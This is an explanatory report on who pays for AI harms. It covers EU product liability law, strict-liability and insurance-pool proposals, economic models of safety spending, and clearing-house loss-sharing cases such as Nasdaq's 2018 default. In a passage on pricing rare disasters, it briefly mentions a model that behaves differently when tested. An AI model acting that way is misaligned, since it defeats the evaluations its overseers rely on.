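The European Union applies joint and several liability to injuries from defective products, and has now extended it to AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), defines software as a product, including software used only through the cloud. A victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect once the victim shows that one is likely, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

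Several companies can be liable for the same injury:

- the maker of the finished product, including a company that sells it under its own brand
- the maker of a defective component, such as an AI model
- a company that substantially modifies the product and then supplies it or puts it into use
- the importer or authorized representative, if the maker is outside the EU

A deployer that sells an AI agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer. Whichever company pays the victim can seek recovery from the others under national law, but neither a contract nor a national law can limit what the victim is owed.

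The injured patient could sue the model's developer under these rules, but might lose. The developer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. It isn't enough to prove that the hospital couldn't find the defect, or that the developer didn't. Because the test covers the whole time the product was under the developer's control, a developer that still runs or updates its model has to keep up with new research. The hospital is probably not liable under the directive if it only used the product, though the patient could still sue it for negligence.

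The directive does not help the payroll company's clients, because it covers only people's injuries and damage to their property or data, not purely financial losses. Even if a similar system had injured someone, the developer could escape liability by showing that the defect came from how the deployer designed its product around the model.

One clause lets a manufacturer agree not to recover money from a small company whose software it builds into its product. This protects small suppliers but not the small customers of large developers, who are the subject of the Future of Life Institute's complaint.

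Another clause allows but does not require countries to create compensation schemes, or use existing ones, for victims who get nothing because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or because nobody can be held liable under the directive. The schemes should preferably not use public money. An industry fund with an exhaustion trigger would fit this description, and a country could also let it pay when a defect was undiscoverable.

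Countries must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) includes products that reach the market on that day, which an earlier version of the text would have excluded. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification, even through a software update, makes a product count as new, so frequently updated models may not stay under the old rules for long.

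Many countries looked likely to miss the deadline. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. The laws will also differ. Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and eight other countries are keeping it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). A developer could therefore owe a patient damages in Finland for a defect that would not make it liable in Germany.

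Claims outside the directive, including those for lost money, still depend on other national laws. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new rules, whereas a leading centre-right member says the EU's AI Act is enough.

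### Putting catastrophes on the developer

For catastrophes, Trout would make the developer strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) and protect everyone else in the supply chain from claims, an approach he borrows from nuclear law. His rule would also cover events that could easily have become catastrophes, and he would add compulsory insurance and a liability cap.

Trout argues for making one company exclusively liable mainly because of insurance. If victims could sue the developer, the cloud provider and fifty deployers over the same accident, each of their insurers would have to set aside money for it. If only the developer could be liable, insurers could put all of that money behind one policy, and there would be less litigation. Trout defends the cap because bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. A cap well above the developer's wealth, with compulsory insurance, would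 still put more money at stake than the developer's own wealth. He doubts that raising the cap far above, say, $200 billion would make anyone more careful. But $200 billion is ten times what he later estimated private insurers could cover for one company, so a cap near that level would leave most of the loss to a pool or the state.

One objection is that deployers would have less reason to take care. A utility could connect a model to its control systems without a manual override and owe nothing to anyone harmed as a result. Trout could reply that the developer would require safeguards in its contracts and cut off customers who ignored them. That might work with a few large customers, but a developer can't inspect thousands of customers or cut off someone who has downloaded its model.

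The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 handles this better. It would make developers strictly liable if one of their most powerful models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deployers would be exempt from this new liability, and contracts that force other firms to indemnify the developer would be void. But the bill leaves existing negligence law in place, so victims could still sue a careless utility. Insurers would therefore have to hold money against claims on deployers as well, which Trout wants to avoid. Some American senators would go further and hold both makers and users of advanced models liable for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

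An EU country could not simply enact Trout's cap or his protection for other companies, because the directive forbids limits on liability for the injuries it covers and requires countries to keep several companies liable.

### Which rule suits which loss

For an ordinary loss at one deployer, the deployer or its insurer should pay first, then recover from the developer if a fault in the model caused the loss. The deployer usually knows the victim and chose what the model could do, and many of these claims are too small to justify a long argument about fault. If the deployer caused the loss by leaving out an obvious check, as the payroll company did in the original example, it should recover nothing.

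The developer should bear the full loss from a hidden flaw in the model, and a contractual cap should not prevent a deployer that had no way to find the flaw from recovering its loss. If the flaw injures people at thousands of deployers, the victims should be able to claim directly from the developer, because thousands of separate recovery claims by deployers would waste much of the money.

When both companies were careless, joint and several liability is the best protection for outsiders, and the companies can afterwards divide the loss between themselves according to fault. This will sometimes be unfair to a rich developer whose customer cannot pay its share, but the developer, unlike the victim, chose to do business with that customer.

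The case for strict developer liability is strong for catastrophes, since few deployers could pay and the worst risks probably come from the model itself, but the case for making that liability exclusive is weaker. A reasonable compromise would let the developer's insurer recover from a deployer that had ignored a written safety condition, up to the limit of the deployer's insurance. Both insurers would then have to hold reserves for some of the same losses, but the utility would have a reason to install the override.

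## What economic models predict about shared losses and safety

How much a developer spends on preventing an accident depends partly on who would pay for the harm. Economists study this with a simple model in which a company knows what share of the loss it would bear and chooses how much to spend on safety.

Suppose a developer's AI could cause an accident with $40 billion of harm. If the developer spends x million dollars a year on safety, the probability of the accident that year is

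p(x) = 0.04 · exp(−x/50).

With no safety spending the risk is 4%, and every $35 million halves it. (The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured this curve for a real developer.) The developer is liable whether or not it was careless, and it wants the lowest average cost. If the accident would cost the developer itself L million dollars, it minimizes

x + p(x)L.

An extra $1 million of safety spending reduces the developer's expected loss by (0.04/50) · exp(−x/50) · L million dollars. It keeps spending until that saving falls to $1 million, which gives

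x = 50 · ln(L/1250).

Substituting this into the first formula gives an accident probability of 50/L, so a developer with twice as much to lose is half as likely to have an accident. A developer with less than $1.25 billion to lose spends nothing on safety.

### What the developer has to lose

The table shows three developers that could each cause the same $40 billion accident. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year, except in the first column.

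| Loss the developer would bear | Safety spending | Accident risk | Average harm | Safety spending plus average harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All $40 billion | 173 | 0.125% | 50 | 223 |
| $10 billion, which is all it owns | 104 | 0.5% | 200 | 304 |
| $2.5 billion, with a pool paying the rest | 35 | 2% | 800 | 835 |

The first developer pays for all the harm it causes, so the safety spending that minimizes its own total costs also minimizes society's. The second is judgment-proof and would not pay for the last $30 billion of harm, so it spends $69 million less on safety and runs four times the risk. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proved in general that care rises with a firm's assets and that a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

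Shavell also showed that judgment-proof firms take on too many risky projects. The second developer expects to pay $104 million a year for safety and $50 million in damages, a total of $154 million. It would go ahead with a project that earned $200 million a year, even though the safety work and the harm together cost $304 million.

A negligence rule can lead developers with the same wealth to take more care. If a court excuses any developer that has spent the full $173 million, spending that much removes the liability completely instead of making it less likely. In the model, every developer with more than about $14.7 billion would then spend it, whereas under strict liability only a developer with the full $40 billion would. A developer with $10 billion still wouldn't, because ignoring the standard costs it $154 million, less than the cost of meeting it. The court would also have to know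 how much safety work was enough, which is hard with a new technology.

The third developer also owns $10 billion, but it belongs to a pool that pays all losses above $2.5 billion and charges the same contribution however careful the developer is. The resulting moral hazard raises its risk to 2%, four times what it would be with no pool.

An exhaustion trigger avoids this problem. The developer still has its own $10 billion to lose, so it spends $104 million and runs a risk of 0.5%, as it would without a pool. With the pool, however, the victims also receive the other $30 billion.

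*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) adds the qualification that a company that has already paid for its cover has less left to lose. If the developer put $1 billion into the pool in advance, it would have $9 billion at stake, and its risk would rise from 0.5% to 0.56%. This increase is small compared with the benefit of paying victims in full, and a pool that relied on retrospective calls would mostly avoid it.

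### How closely contributions must track risk

A pool with a low attachment point can still keep its members careful if it charges them for the risks they take. Suppose the pool can observe what each member spends on safety and charges each one the expected cost of covering it, p(x) times $37.5 billion. The developer then bears the expected cost of the whole $40 billion through its retention and its contribution, so it again spends $173 million.

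Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* explains that an insurer can get the same result without watching its customers beforehand, if it can check their precautions after an accident and refuse to pay those that broke their promises. A pool that exists to protect victims would have to pay them first, but it could then recover the money from the member that broke its promises, up to what the member owns.

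Compulsory full cover is the worst arrangement if the pool cannot observe a firm's care, either before or after a harm occurs. Shavell's 1986 paper shows that a fully covered firm then takes no care. In this model, its risk would be 4% and the average harm would be $1.6 billion a year.

Real pools would fall in between. If contributions pass on only a fifth of any change in the pool's expected costs, the developer acts as though it had $10 billion to lose ($2.5 billion plus a fifth of $37.5 billion), and its risk is 0.5%, the same as with no pool. If contributions pass on half, the risk falls to 0.24%. So a pool with a low attachment point can be fairly bad at measuring risk and still do better than an exhaustion trigger with flat contributions. But it has to measure the member's care to some extent, which a size-based formula like Friedman's doesn't.

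The developer would not choose this arrangement, because fully priced cover for the whole $40 billion would cost it $223 million a year, while staying uninsured would cost it $154 million and leave victims to bear the rest. Shavell found that a judgment-proof firm interested only in its average cost never buys cover voluntarily, and that even a cautious one may not. This is the main economic argument for making insurance or pool membership compulsory.

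The alternative is an asset requirement, which lets only companies with enough assets do the risky work. Shavell's 2005 paper finds that compulsory insurance is better when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, since it lets in smaller firms and makes them careful. When insurers can't observe this, the asset requirement may be better because it doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to be careful. But a $40 billion requirement would shut out the developer with $10 billion, even if its work was worth far more than the expected harm.

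Both policies make more sense for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers. Shavell points out that customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which already gives the seller a reason to make it safer. This incentive is weaker for AI because few customers can judge how a model might fail.

### Four peers and a $32 million gap

Under the exhaustion trigger, the pool's other members have a reason to make the developer safer, because they share the losses that remain after the developer has lost its $10 billion. Here that is $30 billion, or $7.5 billion for each of the four peers.

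If the developer spent $173 million on safety instead of $104 million, its risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.125%. The extra $69 million would save the developer only $37.5 million in expected losses, so others would have to contribute the remaining $32 million. Each peer would save $28 million, so no peer would contribute the $32 million alone, but two could split it and each save more than it paid.

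The pool moves that $30 billion stake from the victims to four companies that understand the technology, so those companies have a reason to watch the developer. Stiglitz (1990) made this argument about village lending in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*. Neighbors who must pay a penalty if a borrower goes bankrupt will watch how the borrower uses the money, and they can do so more easily than a bank can. Stiglitz credits this monitoring with much of the success of the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh. Hal Varian similarly studied how a lender or employer can use what people know about each other.

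Stiglitz notes a disadvantage of making neighbors liable for each other's loans: it moves risk from the bank to people less able to bear it. He still found that borrowers gained overall. An AI pool moves risk from victims to rival developers, which is an improvement if the rivals are rich, but a $7.5 billion bill could bankrupt a startup. Rivals may also find it harder to monitor each other than villagers do, because a villager can see whether a neighbor has planted a crop, while AI developers guard their training methods. A pool would therefore probably need its own inspectors, bound to secrecy.

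Free-riding is the larger problem. All four peers save $28 million whichever two of them pay, so each would prefer to be one of the two that don't, and they might all wait. A single peer would still pay the developer about $7 million to raise its safety spending to $132 million, because that would cut the risk to 0.29% and save the peer $16 million. But the risk would remain more than twice as high as it should be.

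Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered a team whose members can see only what they produce together, not how hard each one works. He showed that if they divide exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it will get the right effort from everyone.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof that a team cannot deter all its members from slacking off if it shares exactly what it produces. When output falls a little, nobody knows who slacked off, so the team must cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. In a team of five, those cuts add up to about five times the lost output, but the team can only cut total pay by the amount it has lost.

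If nobody could tell which of the pool's five members had caused a $40 billion accident, and all five could afford an equal share, each would owe $8 billion. Expecting to pay that much, each would spend $93 million on safety and run a 0.625% risk of an accident. To get each to spend $173 million, the pool would have to charge every member the full $40 billion, or $200 billion in total, and give the extra $160 billion to an outsider. Holmstrom calls the outsider's role "breaking the budget." A government could fill it by fining the members on top of what they owe the victims, though not on anything like this scale.

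Unlike Holmstrom's team, an AI pool can usually identify whose system caused the accident and make that company pay first. The theorem applies better to the peers' monitoring, because after an accident everyone knows that monitoring failed, but perhaps not which peer neglected it.

Later theorists found ways around the result. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), teams can often get close to full effort while still sharing exactly what they produce, if small departures from the ideal make it easier to tell who cheated. Rasmusen (1987) found in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that when members dislike risk, a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one after a bad result, works better than other ways of sharing a fixed total. AI companies seem unlikely to sign such a contract. It would be simpler for the pool to pay for inspections with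 a levy on all members, so that none can save money by leaving the inspecting to others.

The peers may also lose more than their share of the bill. Trout argues that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry. If a peer expected to lose another $1 billion of business in the backlash, it would have $8.5 billion at stake. It would then be barely worthwhile for the peer to pay the $32 million by itself, though it would still prefer that another company paid.

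### Sharing a risk that nobody can measure

All these calculations assume that everyone knows the accident probability. An outside insurer needs at least an estimate of it to set a price. The economist Göran Skogh argued that a mutual doesn't need one, because companies can agree to split whatever losses occur as long as they believe their risks are similar. Five developers could disagree about whether the yearly risk was 0.1% or 1% and still all gain from the same agreement.

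When members share losses equally, their contributions don't depend on their risk, so they have less reason to be careful. Equal sharing also stops working once some members believe they are safer than others, since those members will want to pay less or leave. This would happen quickly in AI because developers already disagree about whose approach is safest.

A pool would take too long to distinguish safer developers from riskier ones by their loss records alone. A developer with a 0.5% yearly risk of an accident has a 95% chance of going ten years without one, while a developer with a 2% risk has an 82% chance. Ten years without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence that a member is low-risk, so the pool would have to base contributions on tests, inspections and near misses instead.

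Trout is optimistic that insurers can price rare disasters when they know they are covering them. His main example is nuclear power in the 1970s, when American insurers put serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor years, compared with one in 20,000 in the latest government estimate. The insurers' figure turned out to be the right order of magnitude. He also argues that AI is easier to assess than reactors were, since testers can attack a live model cheaply to see how it fails. Such testing helps with failures that testers think to look for, but less with a model that behaves differently during a test or a new model whose abilities nobody has seen before.

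In the model, a pricing error as large as the gap between those two nuclear estimates could eliminate spending on safety. If a pool covered the entire $40 billion and charged a fiftieth of the true cost, the developer would act as if it had $800 million to lose and would spend nothing on safety. If the developer had to bear the first $2.5 billion of losses itself, as a retention, it would spend at least $35 million however badly the pool priced the rest.

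Safety regulation can also limit the damage, because firms must take required precautions whatever price they face. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Liability is weak when firms can't pay or victims don't sue, and regulation is weak when the regulator doesn't understand the risk. Frontier AI has both problems, so a minimum standard would be useful alongside a pool but shouldn't replace it.

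### Can insurers act as regulators?

The model helps explain a long-running debate among legal scholars over whether insurance can make companies safer despite moral hazard. According to Trout, an insurer can increase a company's care by more than its coverage reduces it only if something was already keeping the company from taking enough care.

In the model, a developer that could pay the full $40 billion already spends the right amount on safety, so insurance could only leave its risk unchanged or raise it. For the developer with $10 billion, an insurer could reduce the risk from 0.5% to 0.125%. Trout says insurers could also improve safety where developers race for market share, hope for a government rescue or have overconfident founders. How much of this possible improvement insurers achieve depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete. For AI, he favors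 one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few big developers against catastrophes. He would bar those developers from insuring through their own subsidiaries (captives) instead, because a subsidiary is not independent enough to restrain its parent company.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical because, in Trout's summary, insurers often fail to control moral hazard or coordinate with each other, they underprice risks to win customers, and they sometimes encourage box-ticking or help customers hide information. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since argued that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. If they are right, contributions might reflect less than a fifth of the difference between a careful developer and a reckless one, and a pool with a low attachment point would be worse for safety than no pool.

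One of their complaints, especially awkward for Trout, is that a liability insurer can save money by preventing successful lawsuits as well as accidents. In the model, halving the accident risk costs $35 million. If $20 million of legal work would halve the chance that a court held the developer liable, the insurer would save the same amount in claims for $15 million less, but the public would be no safer. Trout and colleagues accept that this happens in cyber insurance, where lawyers have kept the findings of investigations quiet so that nobody could use them as evidence of negligence, which also prevents other companies from learning from the failure.

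Trout proposes combining disclosure rules with strict liability for catastrophes, so that lawyers have less to dispute. He cites American workplaces, where employers became clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' safety engineers probably contributed to the decline, but machinery and the mix of jobs also changed greatly over that period.

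The two sides disagree less than it seems. The sceptics accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and Trout accepts that it won't do so for AI without government intervention. Trout doesn't estimate the size of any effect in his framework, so the framework can show where insurance might help but not whether the benefits would outweigh moral hazard in a particular pool.

### Rescues, races and shared defects

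So far, the model includes only money that victims could collect. But a developer's owners may also expect large future profits, which they lose if it goes bankrupt. Suppose those profits are worth $20 billion to them, on top of the $10 billion the company owns. Without a pool, they have $30 billion to lose, so the developer spends $159 million on safety and its risk is 0.17%. If a pool takes the $10 billion but keeps the company in business under the same owners, they have only $10 billion to lose, and the risk triples to 0.5%.

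An exhaustion trigger therefore leaves incentives unchanged only if the owners lose the company as well as its cash. The pool could still keep a useful business running under new owners. Friedman's suggestion of rescuing firms that are close to a safety breakthrough would be much safer on those terms.

A race for market share makes safety more expensive, because a developer that spends more on safety releases its product later and loses sales. If each dollar spent on safety also costs a dollar in lost sales, the developer's accident risk doubles. The risk rises from 0.5% to 1% for the developer with $10 billion to lose, and from 0.125% to 0.25% even for one that bears the full $40 billion, directly or through a perfectly priced contribution.

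A pool that required the same precautions from every member could help with this, since no member would fall behind the others by taking them. American insurance law exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, according to Trout, although a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a competitor. The bigger obstacle is that foreign rivals, or domestic ones that refused to join, could skip the precautions.

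The peers' incentives also weaken if a single defect can hit several members. Suppose there is a 50% chance that whatever causes the developer's accident would bankrupt a given peer anyway. The peer would then lose its money even if the developer were safer, so the value to it of making the developer safer falls from $28 million to $14 million. Covering the $32 million gap now takes three peers instead of two. But a peer that found the shared defect while inspecting the developer could also fix it in its own models, which might be worth far more to it than $14 million.

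## How clearing houses share the losses of a failed member

A clearing house guarantees trades between its members, and if one member fails, the others may have to pay part of what it owes. Financial traders have pooled losses this way since the nineteenth century.

Suppose a power company agrees to buy next year's electricity from a trader at €40 a unit. The clearing house takes over both sides of the deal, buying from the trader and selling to the power company. If the market price drops to €38, the power company has lost €2 a unit, which it pays to the clearing house, and the clearing house passes the money on to the trader. As long as everyone pays, the clearing house neither gains nor loses. If the power company cannot pay, the clearing house still owes the trader, and it bears any further fall in price until it has sold the power company's side of the deal to somebody else.

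### Who pays, and in what order

*Model risk at central counterparties* (Huang and Takáts, 2020) describes the usual waterfall. The table applies it to two losses, using invented amounts in millions of dollars.

| Whose money | Available | Loss of $400 million | Loss of $650 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed member's collateral | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Failed member's share of the default fund | 20 | 20 | 20 |
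| Clearing house's own capital | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Surviving members' shares of the default fund | 130 | 70 | 130 |
| Retrospective calls on surviving members | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Cuts to winning traders' gains | 200 | 0 | 60 |

International standards require a member's collateral to cover at least 99% of possible losses over the time it would take to close its positions, usually two to ten days. A member that makes larger bets must therefore post more collateral, and the clearing house cannot use that collateral to cover anyone else's losses. The default fund, which covers rarer losses, also uses the failed member's own contribution before the other members' contributions.

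The clearing house decides how much collateral to demand, and it may be tempted to ask for too little because traders can move to a rival that asks for less. Having its own capital at risk, known as skin in the game, gives it a reason to ask for enough.

Surviving members pay next. Lewis and McPartland (2017) argue in *The Goldilocks Problem* that this makes them watch how the clearing house manages risk. It should also discourage them from bidding low when the clearing house auctions the failed member's positions, because a low winning bid increases the loss they share. This second incentive looks weak, though. A member that provided 5% of the fund would save $10 million by winning with a bid $10 million lower, while its share of the extra loss would be only about $500,000. Competition between bidders probably does more to keep prices up.

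Retrospective calls keep the clearing house open once the fund is empty. They often have a cap, so members know the most they can lose. At Nasdaq's Swedish clearing house, the cap in 2021 was 230% of a member's fund contributions, according to Nasdaq's *Clearing Operations*. Cuts to gains need no new money. In the table, the clearing house owes winning traders $200 million and is $60 million short, so each receives 70% of what it won. The risk of such cuts gives even the winners a reason to care how well the clearing house is run.

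Real clearing houses contribute a much smaller share of the resources than the one in the table. In Huang and Takáts's data, the average clearing service held about $9 billion of collateral, $1.3 billion in its default fund and $39 million of the operator's own capital, which is 0.4% of the three combined. The operator's capital is too small to absorb a large loss, so it serves mainly to give the operator an incentive to manage risk carefully.

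### Does skin in the game make the operator careful?

Huang and Takáts tested that incentive with quarterly data from 39 clearing-house groups, covering 120 product lines, from late 2015 to the end of 2018. They measured how often a member's loss exceeded its collateral, and by how much. These shortfalls are routine, and members almost always pay the difference, but a clearing house with many or large shortfalls is probably asking for too little collateral.

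The table shows the change that went with an extra $10 million of skin in the game. The ranges come from versions of the analysis with and without controls for the size of the clearing service. (The paper does not state the units of its coefficients. The conversion assumes that skin in the game is in millions of dollars, which fits the averages it reports.)

| Measure | Average | Change with $10 million more |
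|---|---:|---:|
| Number of shortfalls | 12.6 | 1.1 to 2.4 fewer |
| Share of cases in which collateral was enough | 99.9% | 0.007 to 0.013 points higher |
| Margin by which that share beat the operator's target | 0.7 points | 0.009 to 0.015 points higher |
| Average shortfall | $4.7 million | $0.4 million smaller |
| Largest shortfall | $61.6 million | $11 million to $15 million smaller |

The link with the largest shortfall is substantial, at roughly a fifth of the average. The link with the number of shortfalls is less certain because it is statistically significant only with the controls for size. Skin in the game and the other variables explain little of the variation, under 2% for the three measures of frequency and under 10% for the two measures of size.

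The operator's other capital, which is not at risk when a member fails, was not consistently linked to careful modelling. In some versions of the analysis, operators with more of this capital had slightly worse coverage. Profits were not clearly linked to careful modelling either, although among the more profitable for-profit clearing houses, higher profits went with larger shortfalls. If these results are right, an operator's wealth does little for safety unless the operator stands to lose it when a member fails.

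This evidence does not prove that skin in the game makes clearing houses more careful. The analysis compares each product line with itself over time and removes changes common to all of them, so permanent differences between clearing houses cannot explain the result. But a new risk manager or a worried regulator could have led one clearing house to raise both its capital and its collateral requirements in the same year. The measures also capture everyday shortfalls, whereas the failures that matter most are rare and extreme. The later journal version, *Model Risk at Central Counterparties* (2024), reaches the same main conclusion.

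### The Nasdaq default of 2018

In September 2018, the default of Einar Aas, a private Norwegian trader, cost the other members of Nasdaq's Swedish clearing house €107 million. Aas had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow, but weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy widened it. On September 10 he failed to pay a collateral call in full, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

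According to *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Nasdaq then auctioned Aas's positions to four other members. (A CCP, or central counterparty, is a clearing house.) The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million from its own capital, and the rest came from the default fund, which held €166 million of the other members' money.

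The main mistake was in how Nasdaq set the collateral. It used the largest two-day price movements of the previous year, then allowed a 50% offset, assuming that Nordic and German prices would keep moving together. It charged nothing extra for the size of Aas's position, although he held a large part of a shrinking market and his contracts would be expensive to sell. Lehman Brothers had a far larger but better balanced portfolio. When it failed in 2008, a London clearing house unwound $9 trillion of its interest rate swaps and used only about a third of the collateral Lehman had posted.

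The other members bore 15 times as much of the loss as Nasdaq, but having that much at stake did not prevent it. They did not set Aas's collateral, and they probably could not see how large his position was. Members of a pool can monitor each other only if they have information and some power to act on it.

Buli reported for Reuters that members had two business days to refill the fund or face default themselves. They did so, although many were already under some strain. *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* reports 49 collateral shortfalls in the clearing house's disclosures for the end of that month.

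Three days after the default, Nasdaq added about €19 million of its own capital for 90 days, to be spent before the members' remaining money (Nasdaq Clearing, 2018). It later set up a voluntary programme to compensate members, and pursued claims against Aas's estate. By September 2021 it expected the two together to cover about 80% of the initial loss. That month it abolished a shared fund that had backed all its markets, so members trading shares would no longer pay for a member's failure in the electricity market.

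Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine* reports that the Swedish regulator found serious deficiencies at the clearing house, including insufficient collateral calls, and fined it SEK 300 million. A court cut the fine to SEK 250 million, and the case ended in October 2023. The final fine was worth about €24 million at the 2018 exchange rate, more than three times what Nasdaq had lost through its own layer of the waterfall. An operator that expects such fines has a reason to be careful even if its skin in the game is small, though this fine took five years to become final.

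Nasdaq has since left the business, selling its Nordic power futures to the exchange group Euronext (FOW, 2025). Euronext (2026) says all open positions had moved to its own clearing house by March 16, 2026. It is hard to attribute the sale to the default, which happened nearly seven years earlier.

### A clearing house that gambled

Nasdaq's clearing house survived because it could draw on its members' money. The Paris commodities clearing house that failed in 1974 had no right to call on its surviving members for money, so its own equity had to absorb any losses that a failed member's collateral did not cover. *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2017) reconstructs what happened from French archives.

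Sugar prices rose sixfold in the year to November 1974, and about 600 small investors bet on further rises through a broker called Nataf. The clearing house kept its collateral requirement at about 10% of the sugar price, which was reasonable for an average member. But Nataf's share of all open positions grew from 9% in January to 56% by the time the broker failed. The clearing house had the power to require more from a large or risky member but never used it.

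When prices fell, many of the investors stopped paying. Nataf's account went into deficit by 2 million francs on November 25, when the clearing house still held 74 million francs of Nataf's collateral. The clearing house kept registering Nataf's trades and waited a week to declare a default, and by then the shortfall had used up the collateral. It then backed a suspension of trading, because an emergency rule would have settled contracts at the average price of the previous 20 trading days, about 7,400 francs a ton, instead of the current price of 6,217. At the higher price, Nataf would have been solvent again and sellers of sugar would have borne the cost.

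Sugar dealers offered to take over Nataf's position at 6,217 francs. Accepting would have cost the clearing house about a quarter of its equity. It refused and relied on the courts to uphold the emergency price. As market prices fell, the dealers lowered their offer to 5,700 francs, and the clearing house refused again. France's highest administrative court eventually ruled against the suspension. The large shareholders sold their shares for one franc each, and the market stayed closed until January 1976.

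Bignon and Vuillemey blame the cap on shareholders' losses. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so near bankruptcy they gain from a gamble that might save the company, even if it is likely to make other people's losses worse. This fits the second refusal very well, because a price of 5,700 francs would have wiped out the equity anyway. It fits the first less well, because shareholders could have kept three-quarters of the equity for certain, so going to court made sense for them only if they thought they had at least about a 75% chance of winning. Overconfidence and conflicts of interest may also have played a part. The clearing house's president owned a brokerage that had also bet on rising prices, though not heavily.

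The same shareholders seem to have favored caution while the company was healthy. Its share price rose an average of 2.3% relative to the market in the days around an increase in collateral requirements. So an operator's capital can encourage care in normal times and recklessness when the operator is about to lose it. An AI pool with an exhaustion trigger would face a similar problem if its operator could decide when a developer had run out of money, because the operator could put off its own loss by waiting. A fixed rule or an outside authority should determine when the developer's money has run out.

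### How much the operator should put in

Clearing houses and their members have argued for years about the size of the operator's layer. Murphy uses a simple model in *I've got you under my skin* to show why. Operators want to put in as little as possible because this raises the return on their capital, while members prefer clearing houses that put in more. Murphy suggests that a legal minimum could help where traders are free not to use a clearing house. Cont and Ghamami show in *Skin in the game* that if the operator puts in too little, surviving members are more exposed to a default than the operator that manages the risk. They also offer a method for calculating an adequate amount.

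Lewis and McPartland think the operator can also contribute too much capital. If its capital would absorb almost any loss, members have little reason to monitor it, to bid well in an auction or to take on a failed member's customers. They recommend that the operator cover a modest first layer of losses, large enough for the failure of a small member. Their example is HanMag, a South Korean broker that lost about $40 million in under two minutes in 2013 by entering the wrong expiry date for its options. The Korean exchange was liable only for losses above $190 million, so the other members paid for the entire loss.

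They also recommend a second layer of the operator's capital at the bottom of the waterfall, after the members' money. A profit-making operator would then lose money if it had made the layers above too small. Nasdaq already had a layer like this in 2018, but the loss never reached it, and it did not stop Nasdaq from asking Aas for too little collateral. Nasdaq's small first layer did not guarantee a good auction either. A bottom layer may encourage the operator to make the fund large enough, but the risk of losing it is probably too remote to affect everyday decisions about collateral.

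Kuong and Maurin (2024), in *The Design of a Central Counterparty*, explain how a small layer could still be enough. In their model, sharing losses protects members but weakens their incentive to check each other, so in a large market they do better to pay the operator to do it. Because members can't see how hard the operator works, they should pay it only if no one defaults.

A simplified example shows the logic. Suppose checking costs the operator $1 million a year and cuts the chance of a default from 10% to 5%. A flat fee gives it no reason to bother. If it earns a bonus B when nobody defaults and loses capital K when somebody does, checking is worth

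0.05 × (B + K)

to the operator, which covers the $1 million cost if B and K add up to at least $20 million. A $20 million bonus with no capital at risk works as well as a $2 million bonus with $18 million at risk. The operator makes an average profit of $18 million a year under the first arrangement and just breaks even under the second, ignoring the cost of tying up the capital. The split therefore depends on who has more bargaining power, and a small K does not show that the operator is careless.

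That is a reason not to judge an operator by its capital alone, but only if the operator's pay falls when a member defaults. The model also predicts that small markets do better with a member-owned clearing house, because members can check each other. This supports a mutual for the few largest AI developers. However, the model assumes that members fail independently, and developers whose systems share a defect would not.

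The evidence for using some of the operator's money before the members' money is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount. No clearing service in Huang and Takáts's data had more than $272 million of skin in the game, so the results cannot show the effect of a much larger layer.

PostTrade 360's *BoE targets CCP resilience in fresh proposals* reports that the Bank of England set July 18, 2026 as the start date for new basic rules for clearing houses and similar institutions, and was consulting on further measures to make clearing houses more resilient. The Bank's *FMI annual report 2025/26* (2026) covers stress tests and an international simulation of a member's default in 2025.

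### What an AI pool could copy

Only three clearing houses failed in the 50 years to 2018, according to BIS's *CCP failures* (2018). But about 90% of the money clearing houses hold in advance is collateral, which members post against their own losses, and nearly all the rest is the members' shared fund. In the earlier AI example, by contrast, the pool pays $400 million of a $700 million loss, or 57%. The clearing houses' record is therefore better evidence for making each member cover its own losses than for pooling them.

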